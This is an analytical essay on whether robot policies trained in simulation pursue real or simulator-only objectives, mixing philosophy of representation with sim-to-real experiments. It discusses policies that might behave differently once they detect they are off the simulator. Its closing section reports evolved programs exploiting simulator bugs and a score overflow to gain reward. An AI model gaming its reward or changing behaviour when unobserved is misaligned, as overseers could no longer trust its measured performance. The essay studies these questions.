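A policy can in effect treat a physical table as another simulation in two ways. It may represent the fact that it has been in simulators and wrongly represent the table as part of another one. Or it may have no such representation and process all inputs the same way, whether simulated or real. A small network that moves an arm is almost certainly the second kind. The two kinds of policy can behave identically for years, but if someone then provides convincing evidence that the table is physical, only the first kind could change its behaviour in response.

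A policy whose objective is confined to simulation might still reach for a real block, even when its sensors indicate that it is probably on hardware. Suppose that its objective assigns a value of 1 to reaching a simulated block and 0 to reaching a wooden one, with a penalty of 0.1 for moving. Reaching is then the better choice whenever the probability of being in a simulator is above 10 per cent, so the policy should still reach if its cameras suggest that the table is 80 per cent likely to be physical. Premise 5 of the inference, that a policy with a confined objective would have acted differently on hardware, therefore requires sensor information strong enough to push the probability of simulation below that threshold, which is low when the penalty for moving is small.

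The small network doesn't represent where it is, so all four readings predict the same behaviour on an ordinary table. If one of them is correct, something other than that behaviour must make it correct.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers' stock example of this problem is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past. In a pond these are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws. Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, introduces the frog as the animal that philosophers interested in misrepresentation turned to. The signal in the frog's brain could mean "fly", "food", or "small dark moving thing", and the frog has made a mistake about the pellet only if the signal means "fly" or "food". For the arm, simulated blocks correspond to the flies and a wooden block to the pellet, but the engineers wanted the arm to act on the wooden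 block all along.

In teleological theories, what a representation is about depends on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories explain what a representation is about in terms of functions, and proponents usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection "or by some other similar process". Training a network on reward seems to be such a process.

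Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics distinguishes the part of a system that produces a signal from the part that consumes it. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) explains this with monkeys' alarm calls. The response of the monkeys that hear a call determines what it means, and the call is true in the circumstances that make that response appropriate. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its eye produces the signal, and its tongue and gut consume the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought them food, so the signal means food and is false when a pellet triggers it.

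The arm's vision layers produce a signal that its motor layers use to guide movement. During training, these movements earned reward only when a simulated block was in the right place. On this account, the signal is about simulated blocks, and reaching for a wooden one is a mistake, even though it is what the engineers want.

Millikan (1990) also gives an argument for the other side in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, using the example of male hoverflies, which chase passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast an image crosses the eye. A rival rule could match the hoverfly's in every case its ancestors met, but have it stay put at certain speeds that they never met. Millikan denies that the hoverfly is following the rival rule, because the exception does nothing to explain why its ancestors caught females. Adding "only in a simulator"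 to a learned goal looks like the same kind of exception.

Both arguments rest on what explained success in training, but they reach different conclusions because that explanation can be described at different levels. "The gripper reached the block" applies equally well to a real table, unlike "The program found two stored positions within a centimetre of each other".

The engineers' plans complicate the history further. A screwdriver can get a purpose from its user. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a user who means to drive one particular screw into one particular piece of wood, and that becomes the screwdriver's purpose on that occasion. Similarly, engineers who mean to sell warehouse robots could give a policy the purpose of reaching physical blocks before it has ever been used on one. And if they try twenty policies on hardware and keep the one that works, physical blocks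 are part of the selection history after all.

Karen Neander, another defender of teleological theories, argued that the frog's signal is about small dark moving things, because the detector's job is to respond to them. On her view, the signal is correct even when a pellet triggers it. Likewise, a robot arm whose vision layers have the job of responding to a certain boxy appearance would represent a wooden block correctly.

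Jerry Fodor's objection is essentially that two theories built on the same idea disagree about the frog. In the ponds where frogs evolved, catching flies and catching small dark moving things went together, so selection for one was also selection for the other. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor's work of 1990, lists more than a dozen attempts to answer it, and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing. The objection is stronger for robots. Biologists can only guess at the history of frogs, but engineers may have a complete log of every training episode and still be unable to tell from it whether the policy was selected for reaching blocks or for reaching simulated blocks.

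Fodor raised a related objection, the disjunction problem, to theories on which a signal is about whatever reliably causes it. If flies and pellets both cause the frog's signal, such a theory implies that the signal means "fly or pellet", so the frog can never be wrong. By the same reasoning, the arm's objective would be about "simulated or wooden block", and would expand to "simulated, wooden or steel block" the first time the arm reached for a steel one.

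Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes depend on which. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses already do. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows never did. If the arm's network uses the same visual features for simulated and wooden blocks, retraining it to ignore either kind would probably make it ignore both. Neither response depends on the other, and both depend on the shared features, so Fodor's test picks out what the two kinds of block have in common. The test cannot determine whether that is a solid shape or a visual appearance.

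### A coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett thought the search for a deeper fact was the mistake. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine's coin detector that was built to recognize US quarters but also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, where the quarter-balboa counts as a slug, accepting one is an error. If someone ships the machine to Panama and uses it to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, accepting them becomes correct and accepting US quarters becomes an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

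Dennett concludes that the state means whatever makes sense of the job the machine is doing, and that no further fact is hidden in its wiring. The same would apply to a robot arm moved from a simulator to a warehouse. Its signal was about simulated blocks until its job changed, and is now about wooden ones. In the first second after the switch, there may be no fact about which blocks the signal refers to.

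Dennett's approach takes a relaxed view of reference, but it doesn't solve the safety problem. It judges a description of a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, and "block" and "block in a simulator" still lead to different predictions about a policy that notices whether it is in a simulator. On this approach, we also can't hope for a fact about meaning that would show in advance that the policy can be trusted.

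### Blocks made of bits

The discussion so far has treated a simulated block as a stand-in for a real one. David Chalmers (2003) questions that assumption in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. He considers people who have spent their whole lives connected to a computer simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, and argues that most of their beliefs are true, although we would naturally think nearly all of them false. When such a person thinks "I have hair", "hair" refers to virtual hair, a pattern of bits in the computer, and the person does have that.

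On this view, the engine's coordinates are part of what the simulated block is made of, much as atoms are part of what a wooden block is made of. The "engine coordinate" reading of the arm's objective may therefore be the ordinary reading, described from outside the simulation. The crudeness of robot simulators doesn't undermine this point. Chalmers considers a simulation that stores only the shapes, positions and colours of large objects, with no particles underneath, and concludes that tables and books would still exist in it.

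A robot simulator usually has no inhabitant who perceives the block. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), Chalmers later defended the more general claim that virtual objects are real digital objects. Beisbart replies in *Virtual Realism* that, if so, the objects in scientific simulations, such as simulated galaxies, should be real digital objects too. Anyone who accepts both claims should say the same of a block in a physics engine, even if nobody perceives it.

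Chalmers describes a case in which somebody puts a person into a simulation of Las Vegas overnight. The person's thought "I am in Las Vegas" is false, because their concepts are still anchored to the world where they have spent most of their life. A robot arm newly moved to hardware after millions of simulated episodes has made the opposite trip. By the same reasoning, its objective is still anchored to virtual blocks, and the wooden block it now handles is not the kind of thing the objective is about.

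Chalmers thinks that some words, such as "friend" and "action", do not shift their reference as "hair" and "Tucson" do. A friend inside a simulation is still a friend, because being a friend depends on the role someone plays, not on what they are made of. If the arm's concept of a block is like "hair", it is about bits, but if it is like "friend", it covers anything with the right shape that behaves in the right way when gripped, in any material. The second seems closer to the truth for a trained network, because its training never required it to distinguish blocks by what they are made of. That would support the abstract reading, but the support would come from a judgement about the concept, not from anything the arm did on the table.

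### Is "block" the simpler goal?

Underdetermination of this sort is very common, and it rarely stops people from drawing conclusions. All the evidence that bread nourishes people also fits the hypothesis that it will do so only until next Tuesday. People ignore that hypothesis because it adds a condition that explains nothing. "Block in a simulator" also adds a condition, so the preference for simple goals that Ngo and colleagues suggested counts against it.

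Suppose that every extra bit in the description of a goal halves its prior probability, and that "in a simulator" takes five bits. Then the goal "block" starts out 32 times as probable as "block in a simulator". Training leaves this ratio unchanged, because both goals fit every episode. A success on hardware multiplies it by 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability that a policy with the simulator-only goal would have noticed the change and stopped.

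If q is 0.9, the ratio rises to 320, and the successful transfer is substantial evidence for "block". If q is 0.05, the ratio rises to only about 34. Randomization tends to produce policies that are poor at detecting simulators, and for such a policy, nearly all the support for "block" comes from the assumption about simplicity rather than from the successful transfer.

The argument therefore depends on this assumption, and its best-developed form is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system; these summaries are the concepts humans use; and a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but you need only its angle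 of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on blocks should learn the concepts "block" and "orientation" for much the same reason that people did.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into a theorem. They begin with W. V. Quine's worry that two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal structures, and ask when one agent's concepts must nevertheless be computable from another's. Imagine two cameras pointed at a block, each with its own random noise. The block's orientation meets two conditions:

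- Mediation: once you know the orientation, the left image tells you nothing more about the right image.
- Redundancy: you can work out the orientation from either image alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If another agent makes the same predictions and its internal variables also account for the link between the two images, then all the information the images share must pass through those variables. The orientation is part of that information, so it must be computable from them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other agent might use either the raw left image or the raw right image as its internal variable, so a concept that is guaranteed to translate must be recoverable from each image. The results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

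This is a good reason to expect a capable vision network to encode a block's orientation in some form, but it doesn't help us choose between "orientation" and "orientation, in a simulator". All the training takes place in a simulator, so during training each variable can be computed from the other. The theorem concerns agents that agree about one distribution of observations, and the two goals differ only outside that distribution.

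Suppose instead that a network has been trained on both simulated and physical images. Rendered images have telltale textures and shadows, so an observer could tell from either camera alone that a scene is simulated. Even when the orientation is known, a rendered look in the left image predicts a rendered look in the right one. The natural latent must therefore include whether the scene is simulated or physical as well as the orientation, which makes "simulated" a natural concept by the theory's own standard.

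Readers raised a different doubt in the discussion beneath *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One proposed separating the claim that useful abstractions exist from the much stronger claim that there is only one natural set of them. Another pointed to traditional Polynesian navigators, whose spatial concepts differ so much from a modern sailor's that each has great difficulty following the other's account of a voyage. The respondent argued that minds may use different natural abstractions, but that these are roughly discrete, so no two are close enough to be mistaken for each other. The respondent also mentioned that when people learned that wood consists of cells, they did not conclude that the things they called trees had never been trees. Similarly, a system that found its blocks were now made of wood could go on calling them blocks.

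The hypothesis is still mostly a conjecture. In 2021 Wentworth called it an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematics meant to describe those abstractions, and criticize the programme's progress on both. Wentworth and Lorell cite encouraging signs, including that babies learn a word from a handful of examples and that separately trained networks have largely similar internal representations. These signs suggest that systems share concepts, but they aren't evidence of which concept a system's objective uses.

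A preference for simplicity does not always favour the intended goal. It counts against needless conditions, but it counts just as much against "block" whenever a simpler feature, such as a colour, earns the same reward. How simple a feature is for a network depends on what the network has already learned, and has to be measured. A policy that has seen only simulated images would have to build a feature for "simulated" from scratch. A model that has learned from photographs, video games and written descriptions of simulators very probably has the feature already. The five bits in the example might then be one or two, which would lower the prior odds in favour of "block" from 32 to 2 or 4.

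## Robot experiments that crossed from simulation to hardware

Experiments since 2017 leave little doubt that policies trained only in simulation can work on physical robots. Nearly all of these experiments measured how often the robot completed its task. How strongly those success rates support a claim about the policy's objective depends mostly on what input the policy received and whether the robot ever had to choose between two things it might have been pursuing.

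### Finding an object and pushing a puck

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate objects on a table from one webcam image. They trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a hexagonal prism. Each simulated training image had randomized textures, lights and camera positions, and up to ten other objects as distractors. Colours were random, so only size and shape identified the target. The average error was about 1.5 cm across 480 photographs of real objects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A standard motion planner then used two of the detectors to pick up objects from cluttered tables, succeeding in 38 of 40 attempts.

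The detectors had learned to output an object's position as the physics engine stored it, and those coordinates were accurate enough to steer a real gripper. The goal of picking up the object came from the planner, which people had programmed.

Tobin and colleagues also trained detectors on images without distractors. When the target was alone on the real table, these detectors had an average error of 1.5 cm, against 1.3 cm for detectors trained with distractors. With other objects present, the errors were 7.2 cm and 1.8 cm. If every training image contains only the target, a detector can do well by locating whatever object is there, and the detectors trained without distractors apparently hadn't learned to locate the target specifically. We can't tell from the average error whether their estimates landed on the wrong object or somewhere between objects.

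In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a control policy for a robot arm that had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target on a table. The simulator varied 95 physical parameters between episodes, including the masses of the arm's segments, the puck's friction, the table's height and the delay between actions. Four versions of the policy ran on the physical arm.

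| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the physical arm | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Eight previous steps as input, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of randomization because their policies had the same design. Randomization raised the success rate from 0 to 67 per cent.

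Peng and colleagues then retrained the policy with memory while holding some of the parameters fixed. Success on the arm fell to 29 per cent with a constant delay between actions (17 trials), 25 per cent without sensor noise (12 trials), 48 per cent with constant puck friction (27 trials) and 64 per cent with constant segment masses (22 trials). These experiments show which variables the behaviour comes to depend on when training does not discourage it. A policy trained with only one delay can time its pushes to that delay, and it will mistime them on an arm that responds more slowly.

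The retrained policies failed more often, but no one reported that the policies competently pushed the puck somewhere other than the target. A policy with the intended objective and bad timing would fail in the same way, so the experiment shows what the policy's skill depended on but provides very little evidence about its objective.

It is reasonable to ascribe an objective to the successful policy, because it corrected its pushes when the puck overshot and still succeeded 91 per cent of the time after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. But the policy had no camera. It received the puck's position as numbers, from the physics engine in simulation and from a motion-capture system on the real table. Apart from how the arm and puck responded, nothing in those numbers could have distinguished simulation from reality, so a policy whose objective covered only simulated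 pucks would almost certainly have pushed the real one too.

### A hand that turns a block

The claim that a policy has learned to pursue a block's orientation fits the experiment in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) especially well. OpenAI trained a policy to make a five-fingered robot hand turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. Each time it succeeded, it got a new target. The reward at each step was the reduction in the remaining angle to the target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. A trial ended after 50 successful rotations, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching a target.

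The simulator varied the block's size, the masses, friction, gravity and the strength of the motors. It also added sensor noise and some effects the physics engine left out, such as delays, slack in the joints and small random pushes on the block. The researchers removed these variations and effects in groups, trained a new policy each time, and ran every policy ten times on the physical hand.

| Training | Median rotations on the hand | Mean |
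|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No delays, slack or random pushes | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing randomized | 0 | 1.1 |
| Everything randomized, but a policy without memory | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The best policy's ten trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50, so the medians are rough, but the gap between medians of 13 and 0 is too large to be due to chance. In simulation the same policy had a median of 50. Training with randomization took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years without it. The benefit of memory fits the theoretical account in which a policy identifies which environment it is in and adapts.

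The engineers chose which features the policy received and supplied them in the same format in simulation and on hardware, so the policy did not have to discover orientation for itself. Its inputs were the positions of the fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed to bring the block to the target. The researchers had also meant to include the block's current orientation, but they left it out by accident and found that this made little difference. On the physical hand, either motion-capture markers or a separate vision network supplied the block data. The vision network was trained on labeled rendered images, and its average error was 2.7 degrees on rendered images and 5.0 degrees on photographs.

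At least two objectives are consistent with everything the hand did. The policy may act to make the block match the target, or to bring the input "rotation still needed" down to zero. In an ordinary trial, both produce the same finger movements. A false reading of zero would not distinguish them either, because Andrychowicz and colleagues had withheld the hand's touch-sensor readings, which were hard to simulate, and the policy had almost no evidence of the block's orientation apart from that input.

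The skill was also fairly specific to the block. With an eight-sided prism, the hand managed a median of 5 rotations after further training. With a sphere, it never managed more than a few in a row.

### A Rubik's Cube

A year later, the same laboratory trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which starts with one simulated environment and widens the range of variation as the policy improves. Each policy had ten physical trials at a sequence of 43 moves, where a move was either a quarter-turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube. The best policy, after months of training, got at least halfway in 6 trials and finished in 2. A policy trained with the hand-chosen ranges from 2018 averaged 1.8 moves and never got halfway. Both policies relied on sensors inside the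 cube to measure how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the best policy got halfway twice and never finished.

Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy received them one at a time. In these trials the cube started out solved and the hand scrambled it, because this is just as hard as solving it and much easier to set up. The policy's objective is therefore better described as matching the next requested configuration, not reaching a solved cube. The larger goal was in the software around the policy. The policy pursued its smaller goals with some persistence. When it turned the wrong face by accident, it usually turned it back before carrying on. It could still make several moves with a rubber glove on the hand, with fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a plush giraffe, though the researchers didn't count successes under these conditions.

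Akkaya and colleagues also reran the 2018 block-turning policy on the hand. Its median fell from 13 rotations to 2, presumably because they had since modified the robot. A new policy trained with the 2018 randomization ranges had a median of 1, and the best policy trained with automatic randomization had a median of 42. The 2018 network was unchanged, so its learned objective was too. The number of rotations measures skill on particular hardware, so if 13 rotations are evidence that the objective refers to the block's orientation, 2 rotations are hardly evidence that it refers to something else.

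Randomization had its sharpest effect on the vision network that estimated the cube's orientation. When trained without randomization, the network had an error of 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones, about as bad as random guessing, which would average about 126 degrees. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones. The network trained without randomization had evidently relied on rendering details that predicted orientation in the simulator but not in photographs. Randomization changed which cues the network used, even though the task and the correct answers stayed the same.

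### Over ten thousand policies for one finger

Most of these studies tested a handful of policies. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 11,520, which let them investigate why some policies transfer and others don't. The robot, a single finger with three joints in a bowl-shaped arena, had to reach a cube or, in a harder task, push it to a target. Each policy received the scene through one of 240 encoders, networks already trained on simulated images to compress a picture into ten numbers. The researchers varied the cube's colour between training episodes but used no other domain randomization.

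The researchers ran 960 of the reaching policies on the physical finger with a red cube in two positions, and many brought the finger close to the cube. They then chose 50 policies whose encoders worked well on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80 per cent of these policies brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube. Some of the pushing policies also worked on hardware.

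Practically all the reaching policies did almost perfectly in training, but a higher training reward did not go with better performance in simulated tests with colours that even the encoder had never seen. A better predictor was how accurately a small separate network could read the cube's position and other properties from the encoder's ten numbers when the images were unlike the training images. This accuracy also predicted success on the physical robot, particularly when the test images were photographs. Keeping colour, position and joint angles in separate numbers did not help. Policies with nearly identical training scores behaved very differently on hardware, largely because some had better information about where the cube was, so here too a policy that failed may have had the same objective as one that succeeded.

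Describing those 50 policies as "trained only in simulation" is also incomplete. Their training used no real images, but they were selected using real images of physical cubes.

Träuble and colleagues also replaced the cube with a sphere, a shape that neither the policies nor the encoders had been trained on. In simulation, with familiar colours, every policy brought the finger to within 5 cm of the sphere on average. When the colours were also new to the encoder, almost 70 per cent of the policies did. Many policies also reached a green sphere on the physical robot.

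This comes close to testing whether the objective was "reach the cube" or "reach the object", and the result seems to favour "object". But the encoder had seen only cubes, and it may have encoded the sphere as the ten numbers for a cube in that position. A policy whose objective was to reach cubes only would then have gone to the sphere by mistake. Putting a cube and a sphere in the arena together would have been more informative, provided the encoder could tell them apart.

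### Success rates in 2026

Training in simulation is now the standard method for humanoid walking, according to *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026), and it also produces robots that dance and do backflips. Handling objects is harder, but in-hand manipulation had moved beyond single blocks by 2022. In *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022), a real robot hand guided by one depth camera turned objects of unfamiliar shapes in a median time of about seven seconds.

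Rayyan and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using cameras on its head and wrist. Their simulator supplied about 150,000 indoor scenes, and it varied the textures, lights, cameras, surface heights and the bowl's position. The reward was 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 physical trials in unfamiliar rooms.

They also tested two changes to an earlier version of the policy, which was trained only to imitate simulated demonstrations and succeeded in 57 per cent of physical trials. Replacing its image encoder lowered success in simulation from 67 to 42 per cent, and the policy failed all ten trials on hardware. Having the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes in position lowered success in simulation to 45 per cent, and the policy again never succeeded on hardware. As with the puck, these results show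 that transfer can depend on design details with no obvious connection to the goal.

Both encoders were pretrained on large collections of photographs, so they very probably represent the difference between a photograph and a rendered scene. In this respect the bowl-fetching robot is a better case for the inference from transfer than the puck-pushing arm, because information about being in a simulator could have reached its policy. Whether the policy used that information is unknown.

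Some of the highest recent rates come from systems that don't use a trained network to choose actions. *RESET* (2026) ran fixed programs on four robots, with ten physical trials for each task.

| System | Task | Simulation | Hardware | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RESET*, two-armed Franka | Eight manipulation tasks | 96% | 95% | 80 |
| *RESET*, xTrainer | The same eight | 97% | 91% | 80 |
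| *RESET*, ARX LIFT2 | The same eight | 80% | 76% | 80 |
| *RESET*, Unitree G1 humanoid | Four of the eight | 84% | 33% | 40 |
| Rayyan and colleagues, Unitree G1 humanoid | Walk to a bowl and pick it up | 83% | 73% | 30 |

In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote the control code for the same model of humanoid. The best code succeeded in 14 of 15 physical trials on one task and 10 of 15 on another. Some other versions that had done well in simulation succeeded less often on hardware. People can find out what such a program steers towards by reading it, so these results aren't evidence about learned objectives.

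*Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports 35 per cent success on hardware across four tasks for a model trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. Success rates on hardware in 2026 therefore range from 35 to 95 per cent. Fixed-base arms can nearly match their simulated results, but humanoids that handle objects sometimes fall far short of theirs.

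Training now often mixes simulated and physical data, and the physical data is sometimes easy to miss. *Zero-HLM* (2026) fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot model, for humanoid tasks using only simulated demonstrations. Fine-tuning on 100 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as fine-tuning on 100 real ones, at 43 per cent success. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, a version trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for the version trained on 100 real ones. But Rayyan and colleagues note that an earlier GR00T model learned from robot demonstrations and videos of people. If N1.7 did too, it had learned from physical scenes before its simulated fine-tuning began. It would then be much less likely to have an objective restricted to simulated objects. Its success on a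 real table would also be less surprising, and so a weaker test of what the model would have learned from simulation alone.

### What the newer comparisons vary

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 physical trials to test which kinds of randomization matter for models that turn images and instructions into movements. Varying the camera's position and the table's height helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. Changing the scene at every frame worked better than changing it once per episode. They attribute this to the model attending more to the relevant objects and less to the background.

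A smaller experiment in *AffordSim* (2026) comes closer to the question of objectives. A model called Pi 0.5 had to put a banana on a plate, with ten physical trials per condition. It succeeded in five trials when its simulated training had varied the background, the lighting and the objects' positions, but in only one when the positions had stayed the same. If the banana is always in the same place during training, "reach for the banana" and "reach for that place" earn the same score. The model may have learned the second, or it may have aimed for the banana and located it badly. The success rate can't distinguish these explanations, but a record of where the gripper went in the nine failures could help. With only ten trials per condition, smaller differences mean little. For example, varying the lighting seemed to add ten percentage points, which is one extra success.

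*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026) describes a model that practised with a one-armed robot in the LIBERO simulator. In a different simulator with a two-armed robot, it succeeded in 39.9 per cent of pick-up episodes, up from 10.7 per cent before the training. On a block-alignment task the gain was smaller, from 13.0 to 17.0 per cent. The paper concludes from this transfer that what the model learned is "therefore not tied to LIBERO's simulator or to its robot". The pick-up result supports that conclusion well enough, because a skill that depended on LIBERO's particular variables would not have carried over. But both environments are simulators, so an objective about objects in simulators in general would have produced the same figures.

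Three conditions in these experiments come closest to making two candidate objectives predict different behaviour: the clutter that Tobin and colleagues added, the sphere that Träuble and colleagues substituted, and the banana that stayed in one place. They provide evidence about which object or place a system had learned to pick out. None of the studies gave a robot a choice between a simulated object and a physical one, or measured how likely a policy with a simulator-only objective would have been to detect the move to hardware and stop.

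More successes of the same kind would not supply the missing number. For every physical trial on one of its robots, *RESET* recreated the arrangement of objects in the simulator and ran the same program. The outcomes matched in 95 per cent of 80 trials. Engineers want this agreement because it lets them predict failures before they run the hardware, but a system that cannot tell a simulator from a laboratory would produce it too.

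## Robots that relied on quirks of the simulator

Some policies do well in simulation but badly on hardware because they depend on something only the simulator supplied. These cases are the natural evidence against the inference from transfer, because if a policy can come to need a simulator artefact, its objective might also be about one. In most documented cases, though, the artefact affected how the policy did its task, and there is little sign that it changed what the policy was pursuing.

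### A robot that needed noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much random noise a simulator should have, two years before Jakobi proposed varying it from trial to trial. They measured the motors and sensors of a small wheeled Khepera robot and built a simulator from the results. They then evolved neural networks for two tasks, driving around an arena without hitting four cylinders and driving towards a desk lamp. They did 30 evolutionary runs, five for each task at each of three levels of simulator noise: none, the amount measured on the robot, and twice that amount.

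The researchers loaded the evolved networks onto the physical robot and scored each one out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five networks, but the networks evolved with realistic noise scored best on both tasks. One network, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena indefinitely by always turning through exactly 90 degrees. The physical robot's turns were never that exact, so it could not settle into the circuit. The network was also blind on one side, and the robot hit things.

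The other network evolved under double noise to seek light. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were lit too weakly to register. In the simulator, noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot drove forward. With only half as much noise, the physical robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 out of 10 for how closely it matched the simulated robot, whose performance had been close to optimal.

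That network depended on a noise level that the researchers had set in the simulator. On hardware, the robot lost its means of moving forward but still kept turning back towards the lamp. The loss is a poor reason to think that it had been seeking noise.

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, concluded from this early work that too much noise is safer than too little, because learning algorithms exploit accidental regularities. The light-seeker is an exception, since the excess noise was itself exploitable. The pattern of the noise matters too. Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart, two feet from a bulb, and found that their readings had a correlation of 85 per cent. The usual simulators gave each sensor independent noise, so even a simulator with the right amount of noise could have a pattern that no physical robot would meet.

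### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found an artefact in Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition in indoor navigation. An agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point whose distance and direction it knows. Habitat let an agent that hit a wall at an angle slide along it, whereas the physical robot in the study stops when its bumper touches something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. Agents learned to take these shortcuts, and some of their recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible route.

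To find out whether simulated scores predicted physical ones, Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways, scanned each arrangement and copied it into Habitat. Nine agents with different sensors and training settings each made 45 runs in the room and 45 in the copy. Let sᵢ be agent i's average score in the copy, rᵢ its score in the room, and s̄ and r̄ the averages over all nine agents. The Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

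SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

A value near 1 means that agents with higher scores in simulation also score higher on the robot, while a value near 0 means that simulated scores don't predict scores on the robot.

With the competition's settings, the coefficient for success rate was 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success rates on the robot varied widely. The coefficient was 0.603 for a second score, which gives each success less credit the longer the route. Kadian and colleagues then tested the same agents with sliding on or off and with different amounts of motor noise. With sliding off and no noise, the coefficients rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route-weighted score. They chose these settings using the same nine agents, so the new values are probably somewhat too high.

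Later work confirms that the coefficient depends heavily on how researchers set up the simulator. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports −0.475 for a standard benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the physical experiments. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 physical trials.

Three of Kadian and colleagues' agents had trained with sliding on. Their route-weighted scores, out of 1, were as follows.

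| Agent's input | Copy, sliding on | Copy, sliding off | Physical room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Colour camera | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on a robot, but these results are less severe. An agent's route-weighted score cannot exceed its success rate, so each of the three reached the goal in at least 58 per cent of its physical runs. Their scores in the room averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six agents trained without sliding. The two groups trained with different amounts of motor noise, so the comparison doesn't show that sliding was harmless. Still, the agents trained where sliding helped reached the goal in most of their physical runs, where sliding was impossible.

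### Exploits in digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of programs that evolved to exploit bugs. In one account, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to swim. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, using a simple method whose errors accumulated during fast movement. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and swam at impossible speeds.

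Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the physics engine pushed them out, and the resulting vibration made the robots drift along.

The swimmers and the soft robots did move quickly in simulation, as the experimenters had asked. In a third case, some controllers failed at the task even in simulation. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the controller received a perfect score.

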